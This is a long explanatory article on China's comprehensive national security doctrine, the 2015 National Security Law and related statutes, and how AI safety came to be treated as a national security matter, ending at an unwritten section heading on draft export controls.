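# China's comprehensive national security concept and how Beijing reads AI incidents

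## What is China's comprehensive national security concept?

China's comprehensive national security concept (*zongti guojia anquan guan*) is the doctrine that has guided the country's security policy since Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, announced it in April 2014. Official translators call it the "holistic approach to national security", though some scholars prefer "overall" to "holistic". It extends national security well beyond military defence and espionage to some twenty fields, including food, culture, the seabed and artificial intelligence, and ranks the security of Communist Party rule above everything else. State media still treat it as current doctrine. CGTN's *President Xi Jinping's remarks on national security* (2026) describes it as "fundamental guidance" for security work. Officials in Beijing judge AI failures using this doctrine's vocabulary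 and order of priorities.

### The 2014 speech

Xi presented the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of a new Party body, the Central National Security Commission. He argued that China's security problems covered more subjects and a wider range than at any other time in the country's history, and that their causes at home and abroad had never been so complex. The main points are available in English in Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025).

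Chinese officials have summarized the concept in nearly the same formula for a decade. In it, people's security is the purpose, political security the root, and economic security the foundation. Military, cultural and social security are safeguards, and the promotion of international security is a support. By 2025 the government had added science and technology to the safeguards.

Xi also named eleven fields that a national security system should bring together. *全球安全倡议* (Yu Tiejun, 2024), an article on China's Global Security Initiative, traces how the list later grew.

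| Date | Fields | Total |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | politics, territory, military, economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, resources, nuclear | 11 |
| By November 2021 | new: overseas interests, biology, space, polar regions, deep sea ("information" becomes "cyberspace") | 16 |
| By April 2022 | new: finance, food, artificial intelligence, data | 20 |

The list currently has twenty items, but more can be added. When the government published it again in 2025, it added that the scope "adjusts dynamically" as the country develops.

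Many of the dangers in these fields do not come from an enemy. In a second speech, in February 2017, Xi told a national security meeting to strengthen industrial safety in transport, fire prevention and hazardous chemicals. The government's 2025 account of national security includes the number of workplace accidents in 2024 (21,800), the homicide rate and the average concentration of fine dust in the air.

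### What it means to put political security first

That account is the State Council Information Office's *China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper from 12 May 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* says it is China's first white paper on national security, and that Beijing writes such papers for foreign readers as well as its own public. It is therefore good evidence of how the leadership wants people to understand the doctrine, but much weaker evidence of what officials do in a given case.

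The State Council Information Office calls political security the "lifeline" of national security and defines its core as the security of state power and of the political system. Above all, that means keeping the Communist Party in power and preserving the socialist system. Elsewhere in the paper, the office adds the security of official ideology to that core. It argues that without political security China is "bound to fall into fragmentation and disarray", and that the people's long-term interests would be lost along with the Party. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called political security the highest form of national security.

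Because of this ranking, officials are told to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security, and to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. The Chinese text of the white paper says they should cut the channels through which risks change form and so avoid "cross-infection" between fields, a medical image that the English version drops. If a dairy sells contaminated infant formula, for example, that begins as a food safety problem. It becomes a political risk if parents organise, share information online and start to blame the officials who licensed the dairy, even if the contamination gets no worse. Chinese officials use the term "stability maintenance" (*weiwen*) for the work of preventing and containing such protest, panic and public anger.

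The concept makes the people's security its purpose but puts political security first. Xi explains, in study material reproduced by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that political security is the fundamental guarantee of the people's security and that the two form an organic unity. The State Council Information Office likewise describes Party, people and country as "an inseparable whole". On this view political security and the people's security can't conflict, so the doctrine has no rule for cases where they do, such as when a frank public warning would protect lives but embarrass the leadership. Outside scholars read the ranking literally. Sheena Greitens, a political scientist who studies Chinese internal security, argues that political security is essentially regime security (Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*). Decoding China's *Security*,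 a dictionary entry by Jerker Hellström, also concludes that state security ultimately means security for the Party. The government's own definition strongly supports this reading.

In the official account, threats to political security come from both inside and outside China. "Hostile forces" is the Party's usual term for foreign and domestic actors it accuses of working against its rule. The white paper attributes to them infiltration, sabotage and attempts to start "color revolutions", meaning popular uprisings with foreign backing. In *Sources of instability*, a commentary for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, Alexis von Sydow (2025) observed that the white paper is specific about external threats and much vaguer about domestic ones. But the head of the main research centre on the doctrine, cited by Greitens, sums up China's approach as "internal as main and external as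 auxiliary", meaning that domestic threats come first and foreign pressure matters most where it could cause instability at home.

### Development and security

The doctrine also ties security to economic growth. In 2014 Xi described development as the foundation of security and security as the precondition of development. The State Council Information Office now compares the pair to the wings of a bird or the wheels of a cart. It calls high-quality development the country's "primary task" and national security its "top priority". These labels leave it unclear which takes precedence when the two conflict.

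Greitens sees the balance shifting from growth toward security. The Party used to put growth first, but its leaders now describe the two as equally important, with security as the "prerequisite". As evidence, Greitens cites the 2023 pressure campaign against foreign firms, which the Ministry of State Security reportedly led in place of the economic regulators. The campaign risked driving away companies once thought necessary for growth. Local officials are in a difficult position because they can measure growth but have no clear measure of success in protecting national security. The 2025 white paper shows that the shift has limits. Its Chinese text also says that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity of all, which officials who favor growth can cite.

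The State Council Information Office lists artificial intelligence both among the technologies in which China must move early to become self-reliant and among the emerging fields that need safety supervision. A regulator who shuts down a Chinese AI service over a fault therefore serves the doctrine's goal of safety but sets back its goal of self-reliance.

### One word for safety and security

English separates safety, which is protection from accidents and malfunctions, from security, which is protection from people who mean harm. A leaking nuclear reactor is a safety problem, for example, while stolen uranium is a security problem. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, so the State Council Information Office's translators had to choose phrase by phrase in the bilingual edition of the white paper. They translated *anquan* as "safety" for factories and "security" for data. For three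 fields they used both words, writing "AI safety and security", "biosafety and biosecurity", and "nuclear safety and security".

Translating *anquan* as "security" or "safety" can change what an English reader takes a sentence to be about. The expression *da anquan*, literally "big *anquan*", appears several times in the white paper. The English version uses "comprehensive security" when the subject is the doctrine itself, which suggests a state guarding against its enemies. In the context of disaster relief, the same expression is translated as an "overall safety and emergency response framework", which brings to mind emergency services.

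If a regulator ordered companies to report any *rengong zhineng anquan shijian*, the phrase could be translated as either "AI safety incident" or "AI security incident". It would cover a medical chatbot that recommends a lethal dose because of a flaw in its training, and one that does so because a foreign intelligence service has tampered with it. The company would have to report both, because the phrase doesn't specify a cause.

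Not every use of *anquan* hints at sabotage. Chinese writers who want to be specific can use the ordinary words for accident (*shigu*) and attack (*gongji*), both of which appear in the white paper. The ambiguity of *anquan* matters most before anyone knows the cause of an incident, and in translation, where the English word may be more specific than the Chinese original.

*Guojia anquan* also has two meanings, "national security" and "state security", according to Decoding China. Chinese therefore uses the same term for what Westerners call national security and for the work of the Ministry of State Security.

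### The institutions

The top body is the Central National Security Commission, the Party organ to which Xi gave the 2014 speech. The Party leadership decided to create it in November 2013. Xi chairs it, and in 2023 its deputy heads were three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group. Its task is to direct and coordinate security work across the Party and the government. In an April 2018 speech, *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security*, Xi (2021) praised it for upholding the Party's overall leadership. The commission announces few of its meetings, so outsiders know little about how it handles particular cases. Greitens reports that lower-level commissions extend down to the counties.

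The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Decoding China notes that, unlike its counterparts in democracies, it also spies at home on dissidents with foreign connections. It kept out of public view for most of its history, but in August 2023 it opened an account on the messaging platform WeChat, where it warns citizens about espionage and asks them to report it.

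The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI services open to the public. It works under a Party commission on cyberspace, which the leadership upgraded from a "leading group" shortly before the conference covered in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018). The CAC's remit includes both technical rules and online content, so it checks a chatbot's regulatory filings and also polices what the chatbot may say about politics.

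The Ministry of Public Security runs the national police force. Its officers investigate crime, including online fraud, and keep order at protests. Its work overlaps with that of the MSS, but the police handle most ordinary crime, while the MSS looks for foreign involvement.

### Securitization, and whether the doctrine overstretches security

Securitization is the process by which an issue is presented and handled as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver introduced the term, and scholars in Copenhagen developed it in the 1990s. In their account, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, and an audience accepts the claim. This makes possible steps that normal politics would rule out, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of ordinary procedure. The theory concerns how people treat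 the danger, whether or not it is real. Calling a flood a national security matter only begins the process, which is complete when officials act on the label and take steps they would not take for an ordinary flood.

In a State Council Information Office paper, the Chinese government says it "opposes overstretching the concept of national security" and that its own broad idea of security pursues "neither over-securitization nor absolute security". It objects to countries that impose tariffs, export controls and sanctions on China in the name of security, and maintains that China's own measures serve only the country's survival and sustainable development.

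Critics reply that the doctrine itself does what Beijing condemns. Analysts at CSIS, a think tank in Washington, call it a "highly expansionist political-ideological construct" that now covers nearly all policymaking. In *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (2025), a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Goto Yohei also finds that China interprets national security broadly. Greitens reports that some Chinese scholars have also begun to think about the risks of over-securitization, but expects the concept to keep growing.

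The critics have the stronger argument about the concept's reach. The list of twenty fields can always grow, and every field is to be viewed from the standpoint of political security, so there is no obvious way to say that a subject falls outside. The test of "survival and sustainable development" is too broad to exclude much. But securitization also involves exceptional measures, and these don't automatically follow when a field is listed. The State Council Information Office counts food and drug safety as part of national security, for example, but the remedy it describes is stricter inspection of producers, which is what a food regulator anywhere would do.

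## What powers does the 2015 National Security Law give the state when an AI system fails?

The 2015 National Security Law gives the Chinese government wide grounds for treating an AI failure as a national security matter, but few specific powers to respond to one. Most of its 84 articles set out principles, tasks and duties. Officials have to use other statutes to impose fines, order shutdowns or make arrests. The most important of these for AI is the Cybersecurity Law.

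The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted the law on 1 July 2015. Article 3 repeats Xi's 2014 formula almost word for word. When Li Shishi, then the committee's head of legislative affairs, presented the draft in December 2014, he said China needed a "comprehensive, overarching and foundational" law because the country faced pressure over sovereignty from abroad and over political security and social stability at home.

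### Could an AI failure fall under Article 2?

Article 2 defines national security as a state in which certain interests are free from danger and from internal or external threats, and the ability to maintain that state. DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), lists these interests as the national regime, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the welfare of the people, sustained economic and social development, and "other major State interests". The Hong Kong government translates the standard as "relatively free from danger", which is closer to the Chinese because the original includes the word "relatively".

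This definition covers danger as well as threats, including threats from inside the country, and does not require an enemy or a motive. An AI system that goes wrong by itself could therefore qualify if the failure endangered one of the listed interests. The article sets no threshold for that, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

If a hospital chatbot recommends the wrong dose to one patient, it would be hard to argue that it has endangered "the welfare of the people". The argument becomes much easier if thousands of clinics use the same chatbot and it makes the same mistake in all of them. An AI system that blacks out a province by mismanaging the power grid would clearly fit the definition. A chatbot that tells millions of users the Party should give up power might also fit, even though it injures nobody, because state power is among the listed interests.

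State power also comes first in the list, and Decoding China cites this order to support its view that state security means security for the Party. The order is weak evidence by itself, but Article 15 is better evidence because it opens the law's list of security tasks with Party leadership.

The law does not mention artificial intelligence, but Article 34 requires the state to keep updating its security tasks as the country develops. Officials can therefore bring a new technology under the law without amending it.

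### The provisions that matter for AI

Article 15, on political security, requires the state to prevent and punish treason, separatism, subversion and the theft of state secrets, as well as "infiltration" and sabotage by foreign forces. These are all deliberate acts, so a malfunction doesn't fit the article unless officials suspect that someone caused or exploited it. Article 29 fits an accident better because it covers sudden events that affect social stability, whatever their cause.

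Article 25, on networks and information, requires core technology, critical infrastructure and important data to be "secure and controllable". It also covers hacking, online theft of secrets and the spread of "unlawful or harmful information", so an AI system could come under it by breaking into a network or producing forbidden text.

Articles 55 to 58 of the law require the government to prepare plans for security risks in every field, assess those risks regularly and issue warnings. Local governments from the county level up must immediately report incidents that harm national security, including those that may happen soon, to the level above. They may skip levels when necessary.

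Articles 59 to 61 allow the state to conduct security reviews of foreign investments, key technologies, network products and services, and other major activities that affect or may affect national security. An AI model sold as an online service would be covered. The state can use a review to block a product before it has done any harm.

Articles 62 to 68 cover crisis control. When a "major" event endangers national security, ministries and local governments activate emergency plans under the direction of the central security leadership. An "especially grave" event can lead to a state of emergency, in which the authorities may limit citizens' rights and impose extra duties on them. The authorities must match their measures to the harm, choose the option that best protects people's rights, and lift the measures promptly once the danger is under control. They must report the crisis accurately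 and keep the public informed through a single official channel.

Articles 77 to 79 require citizens and companies to report leads about acts that harm national security, provide truthful evidence, and give the security agencies "necessary support and assistance". Companies must also cooperate with government security measures. If the Ministry of State Security investigated an AI failure, it could cite these articles to ask the developer for system logs or help from its engineers. The law makes no explicit exception for trade secrets.

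The 2015 statute sets no fines or prison terms of its own for companies that refuse to comply. Article 13 says only that violators will bear liability "according to the law", which means some other law.

### What later statutes add

By the law's tenth anniversary, the legislature had built a large body of legislation around it. In a *People's Daily* article translated in *Shen Chunyao on the Future of China's National Security Legislative System*, Shen, a later head of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, counted more than 40 laws related to national security among the 306 then in force. Nineteen of those laws name the comprehensive national security concept. Four of the statutes matter most when an AI system fails.

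#### The Cybersecurity Law

The legislature passed this law in 2016 and first amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the 14-article amendment raised fines, widened the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI.

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is mostly about supporting AI. In the English text of CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the state backs AI research, computing power and training data, improves ethical norms, and strengthens "risk monitoring and assessment" and supervision. The article creates no specific duty for an AI company and carries no penalty. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, written by law firm authors, describes its value as a statutory basis for more detailed rules later.

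The older parts of the law are more useful when a system fails. Article 76 defines cybersecurity to include protection from accidents as well as attacks, and counts anyone who provides a network service as a "network operator". An online AI provider therefore has the same duties as other operators. It must repair security defects at once, tell users about them, activate an emergency plan when an incident occurs, and report to the authorities. Article 30 also requires it to give technical help to the police and state security agencies.

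Regulators can fine an operator up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if it neglects its duties and the result is "exceptionally severe", such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. If a provider fails to remove banned content and the effects are exceptionally severe, regulators can fine it up to the same amount and close the service.

Even so, the law doesn't cover every AI failure. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as code and user accounts) deletes a company's database, it has damaged network data, and the law clearly applies. If a chatbot invents a medical fact while its servers run normally, the error is much harder to classify as a cybersecurity incident. The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI fill part of this gap by requiring providers to prevent unlawful content, handle complaints and correct problems, according to Legal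 500.

#### The Data Security Law

The 2021 Data Security Law applies when an AI system collects, stores or processes data. It requires companies to act immediately on a data security incident, inform users and notify the authorities. It also creates a national security review for data processing and makes foreign organizations liable if they handle data abroad in a way that harms China's national security. The law would cover a medical model that leaks patient records, but normally not a factory robot that breaks a worker's arm.

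#### The Counter-Espionage Law

The NPC Standing Committee's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) is the current version of a 2014 law. Article 4 of the Chinese text counts cyberattacks, intrusion, interference and sabotage against state bodies and critical information infrastructure as espionage, but only if a spy organization or its agents carried out, ordered or funded the attack, or someone colluded with them.

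On that wording, neither an accident nor an attack by ordinary criminals is espionage, however much damage it does. But Article 4 also covers "other espionage activities", which the law does not define, and Article 70 allows state security agencies to use relevant parts of the law against other acts that endanger national security. An investigation could therefore begin while the link to a foreign spy service was still only a suspicion.

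#### The Emergency Response Law

The Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security incidents", a category that includes unrest. Local governments can use it to evacuate people, seal off dangerous places and requisition property. Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law links it to AI. If a network incident sets off a public emergency, officials must follow the Emergency Response Law, and if it causes an industrial accident, they must also follow the Work Safety Law.

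Officials can use these powers without deciding that the event concerns national security. If an AI traffic system failed and caused a pile-up, the city could close roads and send in rescuers under ordinary emergency rules. Yet Shen lists the Emergency Response Law among the statutes that protect "political security, regime security, and social security", which suggests that the leadership doesn't see accident response as politically neutral.

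### From compensation to crisis measures

The mildest legal consequence of an AI failure is an ordinary lawsuit. Legal 500 reports that in China's first case about an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service rather than a product. Chinese law makes producers pay for harm from defective products even without fault, whereas someone harmed by a service generally has to prove that the provider was at fault. A self-driving car is a product, so its maker could face the stricter rule.

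| Step | Legal trigger | What the state can do | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A defective product or a provider's fault harms someone | A court orders payment to the victim | Civil Code; Cybersecurity Law, Art. 75 |
| Official summons | A regulator finds a fairly serious network risk or a security incident | Summon the company's head and demand changes | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 58 |
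| Correction and fines | A provider neglects security duties or fails to repair a defect | Order repairs and impose fines of up to 10 million yuan | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 61–62 |
| Closure over content | A provider fails to remove banned content, and the case is serious | Suspend or close the service, or revoke its licence | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 69 |
| Removal of a product | Critical infrastructure uses a product that has not passed a required security review | Order the operator to stop using it, and fine the operator one to ten times the purchase price | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 37 and 67 |
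| Emergency response | A network incident causes a public emergency | Evacuate people, close sites and requisition property | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 59; Emergency Response Law |
| Limits on communications | The State Council finds them necessary for national security and public order | Restrict networks in particular areas | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 60 |
| Crisis control | A "major" event endangers national security | Activate emergency plans under central direction | National Security Law, Art. 63 |
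| State of emergency | An "especially grave" event makes it necessary | Limit citizens' rights and add to their duties | National Security Law, Arts. 64–65 |

Officials can take these steps in any order and can take several at once. The Counter-Espionage Law isn't in the table because its use depends on who is behind an event, not on how much harm the event does.

The triggers become vaguer toward the bottom of the table. Whether a company repaired a defect is a question of fact, but the 2015 law doesn't define a "major" or "especially grave" event, which leaves both to judgement. Other rules sort incidents by severity and set reporting deadlines, but they don't specify when an AI failure becomes a threat to the nation.

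In its routine work, the CAC relies on the milder steps. According to Legal 500, its national enforcement campaign of April 2026 targeted AI services that had skipped mandatory filings, reviewed content poorly, mishandled training data or failed to label AI-generated material. Officials can punish these regulatory offences without invoking national security.

### Is a general AI law on the way?

China had no national AI law as of early November 2026, but the government's promises of one were firmer than a year earlier. In October 2025 Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) presented the new clause as part of a shift away from a single comprehensive law, which had stalled. By May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, had put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI,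 cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In November Caixin reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, also intended to speed up the work.

The NPC Standing Committee's plan for 2026 lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, but a general AI law is not among them. AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which agencies are to research and draft, with no date set for debate. Legal 500 notes that the government has published no official draft. Scholars have written their own drafts. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, but it has no legal force.

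Rules for particular uses of AI may arrive sooner. In August 2026 lawmakers reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). At the same session they gave a second reading to changes to the National Defense Mobilization Law, including rules on how the state collects and uses data for mobilization. On 6 November the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The agreement does not substitute for a domestic AI law.

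The 2026 plan does not include a revision of the National Security Law, but it allows any bill needed to "safeguard national security" to go before lawmakers when the time is right. Shen calls a similar clause in the legislature's longer-term plan a "green channel". A revision could therefore come with little public warning, though Shen's article points more toward new statutes for particular fields and names AI as a technology that lawmakers should study.

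### Who decides, and who can review the decision?

The 2015 law contains no procedure for declaring that an event is a national security matter. Article 5 makes a "central national security leading body" responsible for overall decisions and coordination. The law doesn't name this body, but it is the Party's Central National Security Commission. But the NPC, its Standing Committee or the State Council decides whether to enter a state of emergency.

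Article 60 of the 2015 law lets each ministry make security review decisions in its own field, while Article 42 gives the police and the state security agencies their powers to investigate and detain. The agency handling an AI failure therefore usually makes the first judgement about whether it is a national security matter. An official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) might treat a faulty chatbot as a breach of filing rules and never mention national security. If the Ministry of State Security suspected foreign involvement in the same fault, it could open its own investigation, and the law does not require it to get the CAC's agreement first.

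The law places some limits on officials. They may not exceed their powers or infringe lawful rights (Article 43), and special measures that restrict people's freedom must go no further than security actually requires (Article 83). Under Article 82, citizens and organizations can criticize security work and file complaints with state bodies about officials who break the law or neglect their duties. But the law doesn't give them the right to challenge a national security decision in court, and it doesn't create an independent body to review such decisions.

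Other statutes offer more protection against particular penalties. A company fined under the Cybersecurity Law can normally ask for an administrative review or sue the regulator. The Counter-Espionage Law also lets people contest administrative penalties, first through such a review and then in court. These reviews and lawsuits can correct a mistaken fine or an unlawful seizure of equipment.

Administrative lawsuits are much less useful for challenging the security judgement itself. Article 24 of the Data Security Law makes decisions in its national security reviews final. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, courts cannot hear suits over "acts of state" in fields such as defence and foreign affairs, and the Supreme People's Court has interpreted the term to include declaring a state of emergency. The Central National Security Commission cannot be sued under this law either, because it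 is a Party body and the law allows suits only against administrative bodies. An AI developer could sue to argue that it had repaired a defect in time, but it would have no clear way to contest a finding by the commission that the defect had endangered national security.

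## How did AI safety become part of national security?

Artificial intelligence became part of China's national security doctrine in stages. The government called for AI safety supervision as early as 2017, and AI was on the official list of security fields by April 2022. In 2024, the year people often give for the change, the Party's Central Committee ordered oversight systems for AI safety.

| Date | Step | Document |
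|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The State Council calls for a system to supervise and assess AI safety | National AI development plan |
| November 2021 | Party leaders name "AI security" as a field to govern | Report of a Politburo meeting |
| By April 2022 | AI joins the list of security fields, which now has twenty | Official list |
| May 2023 | The Central National Security Commission names AI among its tasks | Report of the commission's meeting |
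| July 2024 | The Central Committee orders oversight systems for AI safety | Third Plenum resolution |

### The early steps, 2017 to 2022

The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed mainly to give China a first-mover advantage in AI and to join up civilian and military research. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) finds that national competitiveness and national security dominated the plan. But in a short passage, the State Council also told officials to study how AI affects national security, set up a system for supervising AI safety, and build monitoring and early-warning capacity. In October 2018 the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen officials, held its first study session on AI.

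In 2021, a new research centre for the comprehensive national security concept made a more theoretical argument. The centre is part of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with direct ties to the Ministry of State Security. The centre's researchers wrote that threats were likely to emerge in "new frontiers" such as the polar regions, the deep sea, the internet, space and artificial intelligence. These places and technologies have no clear geographical borders, so they fit badly with traditional ideas of sovereignty. For example, a company can train an AI model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell it to users in a third. The text shows how people close to the ministry were thinking, but CICIR can't make policy.

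The Politburo took up AI security on 18 November 2021, when it reviewed the National Security Strategy for 2021–2025. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the leaders wanted to speed up improvements in the governance of biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security. This item appears alongside Covid-19 control, after a passage on industrial accidents and the safety of food and medicines. AI was a minor part of a long text that put political security first.

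That same month, the Central Committee's resolution on the Party's history listed sixteen fields of national security. AI was not among them, though the list ended with "among others" and so didn't rule it out. According to Yu's history of the list, AI had been added by April 2022. On 14 April 2022, the commission's staff published a handbook on the doctrine for Party officials. It includes the chapter translated as the Office of the Central National Security Commission's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2022). The handbook is the most likely source of the new list, given its date and who wrote it.

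### The commission's meeting in May 2023

Xi chaired the first meeting of the new Central National Security Commission on 30 May 2023. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) reports that the commission asked officials to protect political security and improve the security governance of "internet data and artificial intelligence". The Chinese version lists five tasks in this order: political security; the governance of networks, data and AI; a risk monitoring and early warning system; national security law; and national security education. AI appears in the second task alongside networks and data, two older subjects that already had their own laws.

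Foreign coverage emphasized the AI passage more than the official report did. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* reported that the Party had "warned of the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence". But the official report names no particular AI risk, and its warning about "dangerous storms" concerns national security as a whole.

The meeting took place six months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the chatbot's success made officials in Beijing fear that China was losing the technological competition and that such systems could threaten official ideology and the regime. These fears may explain why AI became more urgent in 2023, but they can't explain how AI got onto the list, because that happened before ChatGPT existed.

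### What changed in 2024?

The 2024 date comes from the CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), the resolution the Party's leaders adopted on 18 July at a meeting known as the Third Plenum. In the official English text carried by China Daily (2024), the Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated the same promise as an "AI security supervision system". Both translations are possible because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

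The context favors "safety", because the sentence is in an item on public safety that also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. Problems in all these areas can arise without an enemy. But the item is part of the Party's plan for national security. In its 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office counts public safety as one of four parts of the national security system, along with social governance, the security of foreign-related affairs and the core security institutions. Officials can therefore treat an AI accident as both a public safety problem and a national security problem.

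In 2024 the Central Committee, whose resolutions bind the whole Party, put its authority behind a dedicated AI oversight system. The Politburo and the list had already established AI as part of national security by 2022, and the State Council had asked for an oversight system in 2017.

### From the order to the Five-Year Plan

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Most of Xi's remarks in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) are about catching up. Xi wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, apply AI across industry, and support it with tax policy, government procurement and finance. Only one paragraph deals with danger, where Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The call for emergency response matters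 for AI incidents because it implies that some failures will happen despite the rules.

In the white paper that followed in May, the State Council Information Office calls emerging technologies a new frontier of national security, much as the CICIR researchers had in 2021. It promises "agile governance", different rules for different levels of risk, and rapid response. It also says China is building a system of AI safety supervision and assessment, in wording very close to the 2017 plan. Data security was much further along. In the same paragraph, the office lists six working mechanisms for data, including emergency handling, security reviews and export controls. It names no comparable set for AI, although the CAC was already regulating public chatbots.

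Elsewhere in the paper, the office places AI under "new technologies", where its concern is social stability. It wants to balance technology against employment and capital against labour, and to let more people share the gains. Officials therefore have a reason to treat mass layoffs caused by AI as a security matter, even if the AI system works reliably.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues to treat AI as a national security matter. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* summarizes an analysis by Chen Xiangyang, a senior researcher at CICIR. Chen reports that political security still takes precedence and that the plan covers ten emerging domains, including AI, cyberspace, data, biology and, for the first time, low-altitude airspace. China Policy calls all ten "newly designated", but AI had already been on the list for about four years.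 According to Chen, the planners stress security to correct officials' old habit of putting development first. Chen also describes China as moving from "follower" to "frontrunner" in AI, so the analysis presents AI as both an achievement and something to protect.

### How scholars explain the label

Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, who are more likely to back a technology if they believe the nation's survival depends on it. Zeng thinks this message works well in China because of the country's historical anxiety about falling behind technologically, the regime's concern for its own security, and rivalry with other great powers.

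This differs from securitization as usually described, in which leaders invoke a threat to justify secrecy or emergency powers. In Zeng's account, the threat is mostly that China will have too little AI. But Zeng also warns in the 2021 article that the strategy could backfire. If security becomes the main reason for developing AI, policy may turn inward and nationalistic, which would damage the industry and China's hope of leading the world in AI.

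Li (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, uses "securitization" (*anquanhua*) differently, to mean working out how to protect national security in practice. The end product is state capacity, such as the ability to detect a problem and act on it. Li treats this as a separate problem from developing a "sense of security", meaning an understanding of why and how AI affects national security. Li Yan works at CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, so the article offers a view from inside the security policy world.

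A Western scholar who says that China has "securitized" AI often means it as a criticism, but Li uses the term for a job that the government should do better. Li adds that practice has already moved ahead, but research has yet to give officials a good framework. On this view, putting AI on the list was only the start, and securitizing it also requires regulators to have engineers who can investigate a failed model.

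Bartley emphasizes central control. Under the 2017 plan, local governments competed to build AI industries, often for their own economic interests. Since 2022 Beijing has coordinated them more tightly, partly because American export controls cut off technology that local subsidies couldn't replace. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticized "reckless investment" by local governments in strategic industries. But in Bartley's account, local governments and companies can still follow their own interests where growth and market incentives dominate.

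### Does the label bring money or restriction?

One view is that calling AI a security matter mainly brings it money and political priority. The April 2025 study session supports this view, since most of what Xi promised was help for the industry. Zhu Qichao's *AI Empowerment of National Security*, a Chinese article from October 2025, also supports it, because it treats AI largely as a tool for the security services. Zhu wants faster adoption of AI for tasks such as intelligence analysis, border monitoring and protecting infrastructure, but also warns about systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

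China's AI boom began years before AI joined the list, so the listing can't have caused it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, when the government concentrated on rapid development. In 2017, Chinese AI companies attracted 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI. National security was already one of the arguments for AI that year, however, and the listing may have helped keep AI a priority after the boom.

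The doctrine's ranking of political security explains China's rules for generative AI better than AI's place among the twenty security fields does. Zeng's 2025 article links these rules, which China introduced after ChatGPT, to the government's wish to preserve domestic stability. That link could suggest that the security label brings restriction, but Beijing policed online speech for political reasons long before it listed AI as a security field. None of the Party and government passages from 2021 to 2025 described above limits how capable a Chinese model may become.

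Two decisions from 2026 show a different kind of restriction, aimed at keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands.

#### The Manus decision

The American company Meta bought Manus, the developer of a general-purpose AI agent, but China's office for security reviews of foreign investment ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets this as a signal that Beijing now considers AI agents strategically sensitive.

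The decision concerned who would own the technology, and nothing in China Policy's account suggests that Manus's agent had malfunctioned or harmed anyone. Just over two weeks later, the CAC and two economic agencies issued a policy to promote the use of AI agents across the economy. They listed 19 areas of use, from scientific research to healthcare, and supported a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. The policy also bars agents from exceeding the authority their users have given them, and users keep the right to make the final decision.

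Beijing wanted agents in wide use at home but was willing to cancel a sale to keep one of their makers out of foreign ownership, so the two steps don't fit either view neatly. The state can review a foreign investment in any field if it may affect national security, so it didn't legally need the AI label to cancel the sale. The label does make it easier to argue that an AI company meets that test.

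#### The draft export controls

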